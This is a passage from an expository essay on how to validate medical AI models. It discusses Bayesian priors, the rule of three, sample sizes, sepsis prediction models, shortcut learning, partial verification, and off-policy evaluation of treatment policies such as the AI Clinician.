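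The model's record on ordinary advice is a poor reason for a favourable prior. A method that the FDA describes for subgroups in drug trials is a poor choice here for the same reason. It takes a weighted average of the subgroup result and the overall result, so it would pull the estimate for the 15 disagreements towards the result for the 285 agreements. A sceptical prior is easier to justify, because a model that only matches the doctors' accuracy is wrong in half of its yes-or-no disagreements with them, though not always seriously.

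*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that when there may be no failures at all, conclusions depend heavily on the details of the prior, including details that nobody has evidence for. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a cautious alternative called conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes. Assessors specify only the parts of the prior they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those parts. A hospital might say, for example, that there is a 70% chance the error rate is below 5%, and leave the rest open.

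### The first positive after a clean record

Caution about the error rate can also mislead. James Smith, who co-wrote the paper on priors, had a newborn daughter, Casey, in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test had never given a false alarm, and assuming a false-alarm rate of zero would make it certain that she had the disorder.

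But the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculate that a false-alarm rate of just 1 in 13,000 would lower the chance that a positive is correct from 100% to 4.9%. The rule of three allows a rate three times as high, which would lower the chance to just under 2%. After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior and put the chance at 5.3%.

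A doctor who used the rule of three as a precaution would therefore have underestimated Casey's risk by almost two thirds. The upper bound helps decide whether a test is safe enough to introduce, but the average of the posterior is the better figure for a patient who has just tested positive. A doctor looking at a model's novel finding is in the same position, and thousands of correct negatives are weak evidence that the model's first surprising flag is right.

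### What weakens a count

All these calculations treat cases as separate pieces of evidence, but patients at the same hospital share scanners, laboratories and staff. If a model fails on one scanner, it may fail on everyone scanned there. A common approximation reduces the number of cases to an effective number,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per hospital and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same hospital. With 300 cases spread over ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 77 and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.9%. If errors depended entirely on the hospital, the 300 cases would count as ten, and the bound would be 26%.

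The loss can be very large in real data. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) uses a British model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 70,349 patients in eight regions, 43% of whom deteriorated. Because that share varied between regions, the data were only as informative about the share in a ninth region as a sample of 281 patients from that region would have been.

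Correlation is also hard to rule out from a clean record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes could mean either that failures are rare or that the tests are strongly correlated. Further successes can even make an assessor less confident under the most cautious assumptions when the initial evidence is weak.

Letting a model try again after it fails makes it more likely to pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through one batch of 300 disagreements without an error, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches. If the hospital planned for ten attempts from the start, it could keep the overall chance of passing such a model at 5% by requiring about 530 clean disagreements in each. Checking progress does no harm if the hospital has committed itself to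 a single batch of 300 and will treat any error as a failure.

Developers often have a good reason to restart the count after an error, because they believe they have fixed its cause. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on how many further tests to require in that situation. A more conservative approach is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the ordinary calculation, a record with one error needs 473 cases to support the same 1% bound as 300 cases without an error.

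Reviewers also miss errors. If they detect only a share $s$, the bound becomes roughly $3/(sn)$, so a 1% bound rises to 1.7% when reviewers catch 60% of serious errors. That share may be especially low for novel advice, because reviewers may not know what a mistake would look like. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

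The length of follow-up matters because some harms appear late. If a treatment can cause cancer after five years, following 300 patients for six months provides almost no evidence about that risk. If only 100 of 300 patients have been followed for five years, the bound for five-year harms is 3%.

Each rare subgroup needs its own case count. Drug safety specialists already apply the rule of three within groups defined by age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If six of the 300 patients were transplant recipients and none of them came to harm, the upper bound on their rate of harm would be 39%.

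The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If clustering halves the effective number of cases and reviewers catch 60% of errors, 300 disagreements with no detected model error count as about 90, and the upper bound on the error rate is over 3%.

### When earlier cases lose their relevance

Counting cases also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining breaks that assumption, and new scanners or laboratory methods can too. Moving a model's threshold changes which patients it flags. Drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters a model's performance after testing, can happen without anyone deciding on it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say that the covid-19 model, which had done well on 8,239 patients in London, needed testing again after vaccines and other new measures arrived.

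If doctors start giving vasopressin earlier, the model's recommendation to do so will no longer be novel. Its remaining novel recommendations will concern other patients or other decisions, and its record on early vasopressin will not show how good those recommendations are.

One simple way to keep using earlier cases is to give each a weight between 0 and 1 before adding it to the prior. With a weight of 0.1, 1,000 clean disagreements from before an update count as 100. The weight is a judgement and should depend on the error in question. A new scanner might make old scan readings nearly worthless as evidence while barely affecting a model that uses blood tests. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend asking experts in a structured way how closely the old and new populations are related, and repeating the calculation over a range of plausible answers.

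### Why a high agreement rate is not a low error rate

Hospitals can measure agreement much more easily than error, since they need only compare the model's answer with the doctor's. The result is easy to misread. On a yes-or-no question, let $d$ be the share of cases in which the two disagree and $e$ the share in which the doctors are wrong. The model's error rate $m$ can then be anywhere in the range

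$$|e-d| \;\le\; m \;\le\; e+d$$

The model's error rate is lowest when it is right in as many disagreements as possible and shares the doctors' errors only when that is unavoidable. It is highest when the model shares all the doctors' errors and is also wrong in every disagreement. If the model agrees with the doctors in 95% of cases and the doctors are wrong in 5%, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

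More cases do not narrow this range. After a million cases, a hospital would know the agreement rate almost exactly but still not know whether the model was right in the 50,000 disagreements. It could learn more by establishing the truth in a few hundred of those disagreements and in a sample of the agreements.

### Sample sizes for external validation

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends a sample with at least 100 patients who have the outcome the model predicts, and ideally 200. Researchers relied on this rule of thumb for years.

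Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the number required depends on the model and the patients. To show how unreliable a small study can be, they simulated 100 validations of the covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% by chance alone.

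Their method starts from how precise each result needs to be. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers calculate a sample size for each of four measures and use the largest:

- The ratio of observed to expected outcomes shows whether the model predicts too many or too few overall.
- The calibration slope shows whether its predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.
- The c statistic is the chance that a patient who has the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who does not.
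- Net benefit weighs the good done by acting on correct predictions against the harm done by acting on wrong ones.

For the covid-19 model, estimating the calibration slope required the most patients, 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. Narrowing the confidence interval to two thirds of its width raised the number of patients to 2,137. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) has since replaced a trial-and-error step in the calculation for the c statistic with a direct formula that gives the same answers.

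The standard method aims for the desired precision on average, so a particular study may fall short. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about how the model will perform. With slightly different inputs, the standard method gave 1,056 patients for the covid-19 model, while their method required 1,181 to be 90% sure of reaching the same precision. Many studies use far fewer patients. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* reports that the datasets used to train and test these models are often too small and researchers rarely justify their size.

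None of these totals is large enough to validate novel advice. If disagreements occurred in 5% of cases, a study of 949 patients would contain about 47. If the model were right in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%, so the study could not show that the model did better than a coin toss. Narrowing the interval to a width of ten percentage points would take about 370 disagreements, which would require about 7,400 patients.

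Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, provide sample size formulas for measures such as positive predictive value, for models that raise a flag above some threshold. They suggest a confidence interval no wider than ten percentage points. PANDA's 42 correct flags out of 75 give an interval from about 45% to 67%. Narrowing it to ten points would take about 380 flags, or about 83,000 patients scanned at the same flagging rate.

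### Setting a tolerable error rate

Whether that much precision is worth having depends on what happens to a patient after a wrong recommendation. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a correct one and $H$ the harm of acting on a wrong one, measured on the same scale. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the recommendation is correct exceeds

$$z = \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary MRI scans, $z$ is 10%. PANDA's positive predictive value is far above that even at the bottom of its interval, so 75 flags are more than enough to justify a scan. If the next step were an operation without a biopsy, doctors might want to be 95% sure, and the same 75 flags would be strong evidence against operating.

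Net benefit uses the same exchange rate. It is the number of correct flags minus the number of false ones multiplied by $z/(1-z)$. At a threshold of 10%, PANDA's 42 correct flags and 33 false ones are worth about 38 cancers found with no false alarms. But some of the 42 cancers would have been obvious to a radiologist. If only five of them were new to the doctors, and all 33 false alarms were also new, the novel flags would be worth little more than one cancer.

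Whittle and colleagues complain that developers often choose thresholds ad hoc or by a purely statistical criterion. Riley and colleagues want researchers to set thresholds by talking to clinical experts and patient groups about the decision in question. The choice of threshold also affects how much evidence is worth collecting. In the covid-19 example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 522 patients to 1,181 added only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit, and they recommended the smaller study.

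For rare but grave errors, a hospital can work backwards from the harm it will accept. If one in ten patients who received a certain kind of wrong recommendation would die, and the hospital would accept at most one such death per 10,000 novel recommendations, the tolerable error rate is 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, that takes 3,000 disagreements without an error of that kind. If the worst result of an error is a repeated blood test, the hospital might tolerate a rate of 10%, and 30 disagreements without an error would be enough. The hospital could therefore let the same model suggest extra tests long before it had grounds to let the model change a treatment without a doctor's review.

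## What past diagnoses can show

Hospitals can run a finished model on past patients' records, as if it had been in use at the time, and compare its output with the diagnoses doctors eventually made. This is called retrospective validation, and it lets hospitals build a track record without waiting for new patients. It is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but the records contain only what doctors thought to look for, so they are of little use for checking a novel finding that doctors did not suspect.

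### How a retrospective validation works

Researchers first choose the cases. It is safest to include every patient who arrived during some period, because hand-picked patients tend to be clearly ill or clearly well, which makes them easy to tell apart. Researchers then choose a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a set of criteria that software can apply to the record.

People testing a model on past cases also have to fix when it makes its prediction and hide any information that became available later. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, list some of the later information that can leak in and inflate a model's score, such as notes written afterwards, laboratory results not yet reported and the diagnostic codes hospitals add at discharge.

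The last step is to validate the model at other hospitals. One widely used sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Validating a model against past diagnoses shows how often it would have matched the recorded diagnosis in patients similar to those studied who received similar care. This is often sufficient to reject a bad model before it affects anyone.

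### The early Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The formula is a fairly simple weighted sum, but it was proprietary, so the model was opaque to the doctors who received its alerts. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

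Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible alert threshold. The area under it, also called the c statistic, is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

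*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

The researchers also counted 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. This is close to a count of the model's correct novel findings. The model raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, so doctors would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

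Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also timed the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its calculations were wrong.

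Even 0.63 may overstate the model's accuracy. Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the early model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time. In the strictest test, they kept only predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

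| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. A flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

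Records hold less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. The Epic model's worse performance then doesn't, by itself, show that it was only copying doctors. To check for the effect of limited information, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and relied on things like vital signs and age. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell more, so its use of doctors' actions probably explains some of the loss, but a good part of it would have happened anyway.

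An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model in different workflows had reported benefits for patients. But at two county emergency departments, the model performed much as it had at Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes across 145,885 visits.

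### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first relevant order. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

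This is good evidence that the updated model can detect sepsis before doctors act on it, but most of its alerts are still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

Two other evaluations, in which the hospitals hid the scores from clinicians, show how much the result depends on the method. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, discarding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics left the AUROC unchanged,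 but discarding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. That restriction may also have changed the mix of patients, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the model relies on doctors' suspicions.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts, evaluated the version of the model that had not been retrained locally. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In the hourly evaluation, it raised 24 false alerts for every true one. This evaluation is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

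The reference standard remains weak in all of these studies. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis began under the standard research definition. A model that alerts three hours before that onset therefore appears early, but its alert may come four hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

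### The pneumonia model and asthma

A model can also learn something dangerous from outcomes that hospitals recorded correctly. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to help hospitals decide whom to admit. One was a neural network, and another was less accurate but produced readable rules. The computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

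The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, and Caruana (2017) explains that asthmatics with pneumonia tended to seek help sooner and often went straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern, although nobody could inspect the network to confirm this. A hospital that used the network to decide admissions might have sent asthmatics home.

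More outcome data of the same kind would not have exposed the error. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, and testing it on another 100,000 records, or on records from another hospital that treats asthmatics intensively, would only confirm the figure. A corrected model that gave asthmatics a 20% risk would do worse on all these tests. The outcomes would reveal the mistake only after hospitals sent asthmatics home on the model's advice, and about 200 of every 1,000 sent home would die instead of 50.

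The model accurately predicted what happens to asthmatics under usual care, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it changed that care. Researchers could have split the results by treatment, but someone would first have had to suspect a problem with asthma. Doctors also tend to send sicker patients to intensive care, which would have made the comparison unreliable. Caruana points out that it would be unethical to collect the right data by withholding care from asthmatics. This problem is worse for models that learn treatment rules from records.

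The error came to light because the rule was readable and doctors knew enough to question it. The team could have repaired the neural network, for instance by removing asthma from its inputs, but decided against using it because it might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more intensive treatment.

This supports Rudin's case for models that people can read, but it also shows a limit of that approach. The doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a discovery would also contradict what they knew. They could confidently reject the rule because they also knew why the records would make asthma look protective. When nobody can think of such a reason, people can't tell whether a rule is a discovery or a mistake just by reading it.

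### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that accompanies the disease in its data but is not a sign of the disease, like the snow behind the huskies. The best-known medical example comes from the pandemic, when researchers in a hurry often took X-rays of covid-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on such data for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks did extremely well on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps showed that they relied partly on things outside the lungs, such as the letters radiographers use to mark left and right.

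In that case external validation caught the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warned that it will not always do so, because some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises when a patient is lying down will seem to detect severe disease wherever anyone tests it. It will fail on patients who walk in with early disease, the ones for whom a novel finding would be useful.

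Doctors' own actions can give a model a similar clue. According to Yang and colleagues, one study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations built models using only administrative data and the care team's activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Those models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. Doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, for example, and the order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for information from the future will not catch it. External validation will not necessarily catch it either, since doctors at other hospitals order the test for the same reason. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to show separately how a model performs before doctors suspect anything.

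### Patients who were never tested

Doctors order biopsies and scans for patients they are worried about. They rarely test people they believe to be healthy, so nobody knows for certain whether they were right. Statisticians call this partial verification. It does little harm where the doctor suspected disease, whether or not the model agreed, because the doctor usually ordered the test. But where only the model suspected disease, most patients have no test result.

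Suppose a model flags 200 past patients whose doctors suspected nothing at the time, and 60 of them had the disease. Some later developed symptoms, so doctors tested 24 of the 60 and 16 of the other 140. Researchers who have only the records must decide how to handle the 160 untested patients.

| How researchers treat the 160 untested patients | Flags counted as correct | Flags counted as wrong | Measured accuracy of the novel flags |
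|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, which the records do not contain | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Count them as healthy | 24 | 176 | 12% |
| Leave them out | 24 | 16 | 60% |

One common method makes the model look more than twice as bad as it is, and the other makes it look twice as good. The records can establish only that between 24 and 184 of the 200 flags were correct, or 12% to 92%. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

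Statisticians can sometimes correct the figure by giving extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. This works if the record contains doctors' reasons for testing and every type of patient had some chance of being tested. The second condition is likely to fail for a finding that no doctor would have thought to look for.

The sepsis studies define sepsis in a way that creates this problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as infected only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and they acknowledge that this left out untreated sepsis. If the model flagged a patient with untreated sepsis, the flag counted as a false alarm. The study can therefore show that the model warns doctors earlier about patients they later treat, but not that it finds patients they would have missed altogether.

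One remedy is to check the model against later events that do not depend on the original doctor's suspicions. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, 2022) did this with a model that estimated emergency patients' risk of a heart attack. Doctors had left some of the high-risk patients untested, perhaps because they noticed something that was missing from the model's data. But many of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die, which suggests that the model had often been right. The method suits diseases whose effects soon appear, but a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms until after the records end.

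Yang and colleagues propose another remedy, in which new reviewers see each record only up to a certain hour, without the outcome or the model's output, and judge whether the patient was already visibly getting worse. The records should include patients who later became ill and patients who did not. The reference standard would then not depend on what the treating doctor did. But expert panels tend to miss novel findings, and the reviews would take a lot of skilled labour.

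### Agreement with experts

When there is no test result to check a model against, researchers sometimes compare it with experts. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries bought in the 2010s, recommended cancer treatments, and its supporters often cited its agreement rate with specialists. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared it with the tumour board of a Bengaluru hospital on 638 breast cancer cases. At first the two agreed in 73% of cases. The board then reconsidered the disagreements without knowing which recommendation was Watson's, partly to allow for treatments that had become available since its first decisions, and agreement rose to 93%. A case counted as agreement even if Watson had listed the board's choice only as "for consideration".

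The 93% agreement is good evidence that Watson could usually include a treatment that specialists would choose, which might be useful in a hospital without specialists. The study did not compare how patients fared, so the figure does not show that the treatment was best for them. It also does not support Watson's advice in the other 7%, or about 45 cases. Recommending a better treatment than the board's would have lowered Watson's score.

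A system that often agrees with specialists can also give dangerous advice. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for STAT that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson for Oncology. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, had trained the system partly on hypothetical patients. Its agreement with oncologists elsewhere therefore partly measured how far those oncologists shared the New York doctors' preferences.

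### Language models on recorded cases

Language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have recently produced striking results on past diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of the patient. The model or doctor then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model released the findings on request. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model to play a panel of doctors, reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines.

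Thomas Buckley and colleagues, in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (2025), gave o3 the written presentations of 377 recent cases from the same journal. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of them and in its top ten in 84%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

Journals deliberately select unusual cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues also used the ordinary records of fewer than 80 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The earlier OpenAI model o1 and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses from the same notes, and other doctors graded the answers without knowing their source. With only the information available when the patient arrived, the model was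 right or very close about two thirds of the time, compared with roughly half for the two doctors. The gap narrowed as more information came in.

These impressive results make it plausible that a language model will sometimes suggest a correct diagnosis that the treating doctor has missed. They are much weaker evidence of how often such suggestions will be right. The published cases nearly all involve a real and usually rare disease, so a system that is quick to suggest rare diseases does well on them. In a general practice, where most patients have nothing rare, the same system could send many healthy people for biopsies. We can't estimate how many from the published cases because they leave out healthy people.

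The people who wrote up the published cases also knew the answer, which affected what they chose to include. Emergency notes are closer to practice, but they too reflect what nurses and doctors already suspected. When a model in Microsoft's exercise ordered a test that the original doctors had not, the record had no result to release, so the second language model made up a plausible one. The exercise was therefore least realistic where the model's approach differed most from the doctors'.

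In every one of these collections, the answer counted as correct is a diagnosis that some doctor eventually made. A model that named a disease nobody had considered would get no credit, even if the patient had the disease. Someone would have to go back and test the patient to find out whether the model was right.

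## What past treatment records can show

A further test can often settle a disputed diagnosis, but treatment records show each patient's outcome only under the treatment the doctors chose. If the model recommends a different treatment, researchers have to estimate how the patient would have fared on it, using the outcomes of other patients who received it.

The estimate depends on two conditions. The records must contain every confounder, meaning anything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. Some similar patients must also have received each treatment the model recommends, a condition called overlap.

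### Confounding in a small example

Suppose 200 patients have septic shock. Doctors have a usual drug and an unusual one, which they keep mainly for the sickest.

| | Deaths on the usual drug | Deaths on the unusual drug |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| All patients | 42 of 130 (32%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |

The unusual drug has a lower death rate in both groups but a higher one overall, because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. Researchers who know how ill each patient was can compare patients who were similarly ill. Without that information, the drug would look dangerous. Confounding can also make a bad choice look good, just as intensive care made asthma look protective.

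No calculation on treatment records can show that the records contain every confounder. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, say that researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge to judge whether they do. The problem is worse for an opaque model, because nobody can see which patient features led to its advice and check whether doctors reacted to the same ones.

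### Off-policy evaluation

Suppose a model recommends the unusual drug for all 200 patients. Off-policy evaluation uses records of how doctors treated these patients to estimate how they would have fared under the model's advice. A policy here is a rule for choosing treatments, and the model's policy differs from the doctors'.

A common method is importance sampling. It keeps the patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice and gives each a weight, so that together they stand in for everybody. For patient $i$, the weight is

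$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's recorded condition at decision $t$, and $a_t$ is the treatment the doctor gave. The numerator is the probability that the model's policy would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. The formula multiplies the fractions for all $T_i$ decisions together.

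The example has only one decision. Doctors gave the unusual drug to 10% of moderately ill patients, so each of those ten has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. They gave it to 60% of severely ill patients, so each of those 60 has a weight of about 1.67. Everyone who received the usual drug has a weight of zero. The estimated death rate under the model's policy is

$$\frac{(10\times 1)+(1.67\times 30)}{200}=30\%$$

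In reality, 73 of the 200 patients (36.5%) died, so the model's advice looks better than the doctors' choices. But ten patients account for half of the total weight. If one more of those ten had died, the estimate would have been 35%.

The effective sample size expresses this fragility. It is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

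The more a model departs from what doctors usually do, the less past records can show about it. For example, the same records give an effective sample size of about 34 for a policy of giving everyone the unusual drug, but 144 for a more conventional policy that gives moderately ill patients the usual drug and severely ill patients the unusual one.

This problem is much worse in intensive care, because doctors there make new decisions every few hours. If a policy recommends one treatment at each decision, a patient counts only if the doctors chose the recommended treatment every time. The table gives the expected number of such patients among 10,000.

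| Chance that doctors choose the recommended treatment | After 1 decision | After 5 decisions | After 13 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 7,738 | 5,133 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 550 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 1 |

Gottesman and colleagues found losses of this kind in real data. They trained a sepsis policy on records from a Boston hospital and tested it on 3,855 other patients there. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero. These patients were also unrepresentative, with stays of about 15 hours, compared with about 52 for patients overall. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

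Even with fewer decisions per patient, the effective sample can be too small to use. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, with two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people.

Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This method, called weighted importance sampling, makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias, and it cannot make up for patients who are missing altogether.

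### Treatments nobody has tried

Suppose that none of the moderately ill patients had received the unusual drug. Their probability of receiving it, the denominator in the weight, would be zero, so no weight could represent them. We could still estimate from the records that half of the 100 severely ill patients would die on the drug. But anywhere from 0 to 100 of the 100 moderately ill patients could die on it, so the overall death rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

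Weighted importance sampling would still give 50%, the death rate of the severely ill patients who received the drug. A reader could not tell from that figure alone that it leaves out half of the population.

Filling the gap requires an assumption. If the drug lowers everyone's risk by ten percentage points, 10% of the moderately ill would die and the overall death rate would be 30%. If it lowers everyone's risk by a sixth, the overall rate would be about 33%. Both assumptions fit the data on severely ill patients exactly. The drug could also harm people who are less ill. The records cannot show which of these possibilities is correct, though pharmacology may help to choose between them.

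More elaborate estimators also make such assumptions, but less visibly. A doubly robust estimator first predicts each patient's outcome with a statistical model, then corrects the predictions using the weighted patients' actual outcomes. If no patient in the records received the recommended treatment, the estimate is just the uncorrected prediction. If only a few did, the correction is unreliable, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that these estimators still depend on the effective sample size.

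### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how they use both.

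The team built the model from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They divided each patient's first days of sepsis into four-hour periods and used software to sort the patients' measurements into 750 typical conditions, or states. Combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors gave 25 possible treatments. The team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. Survival added 100 points and death subtracted 100, and the team used an algorithm to find the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.

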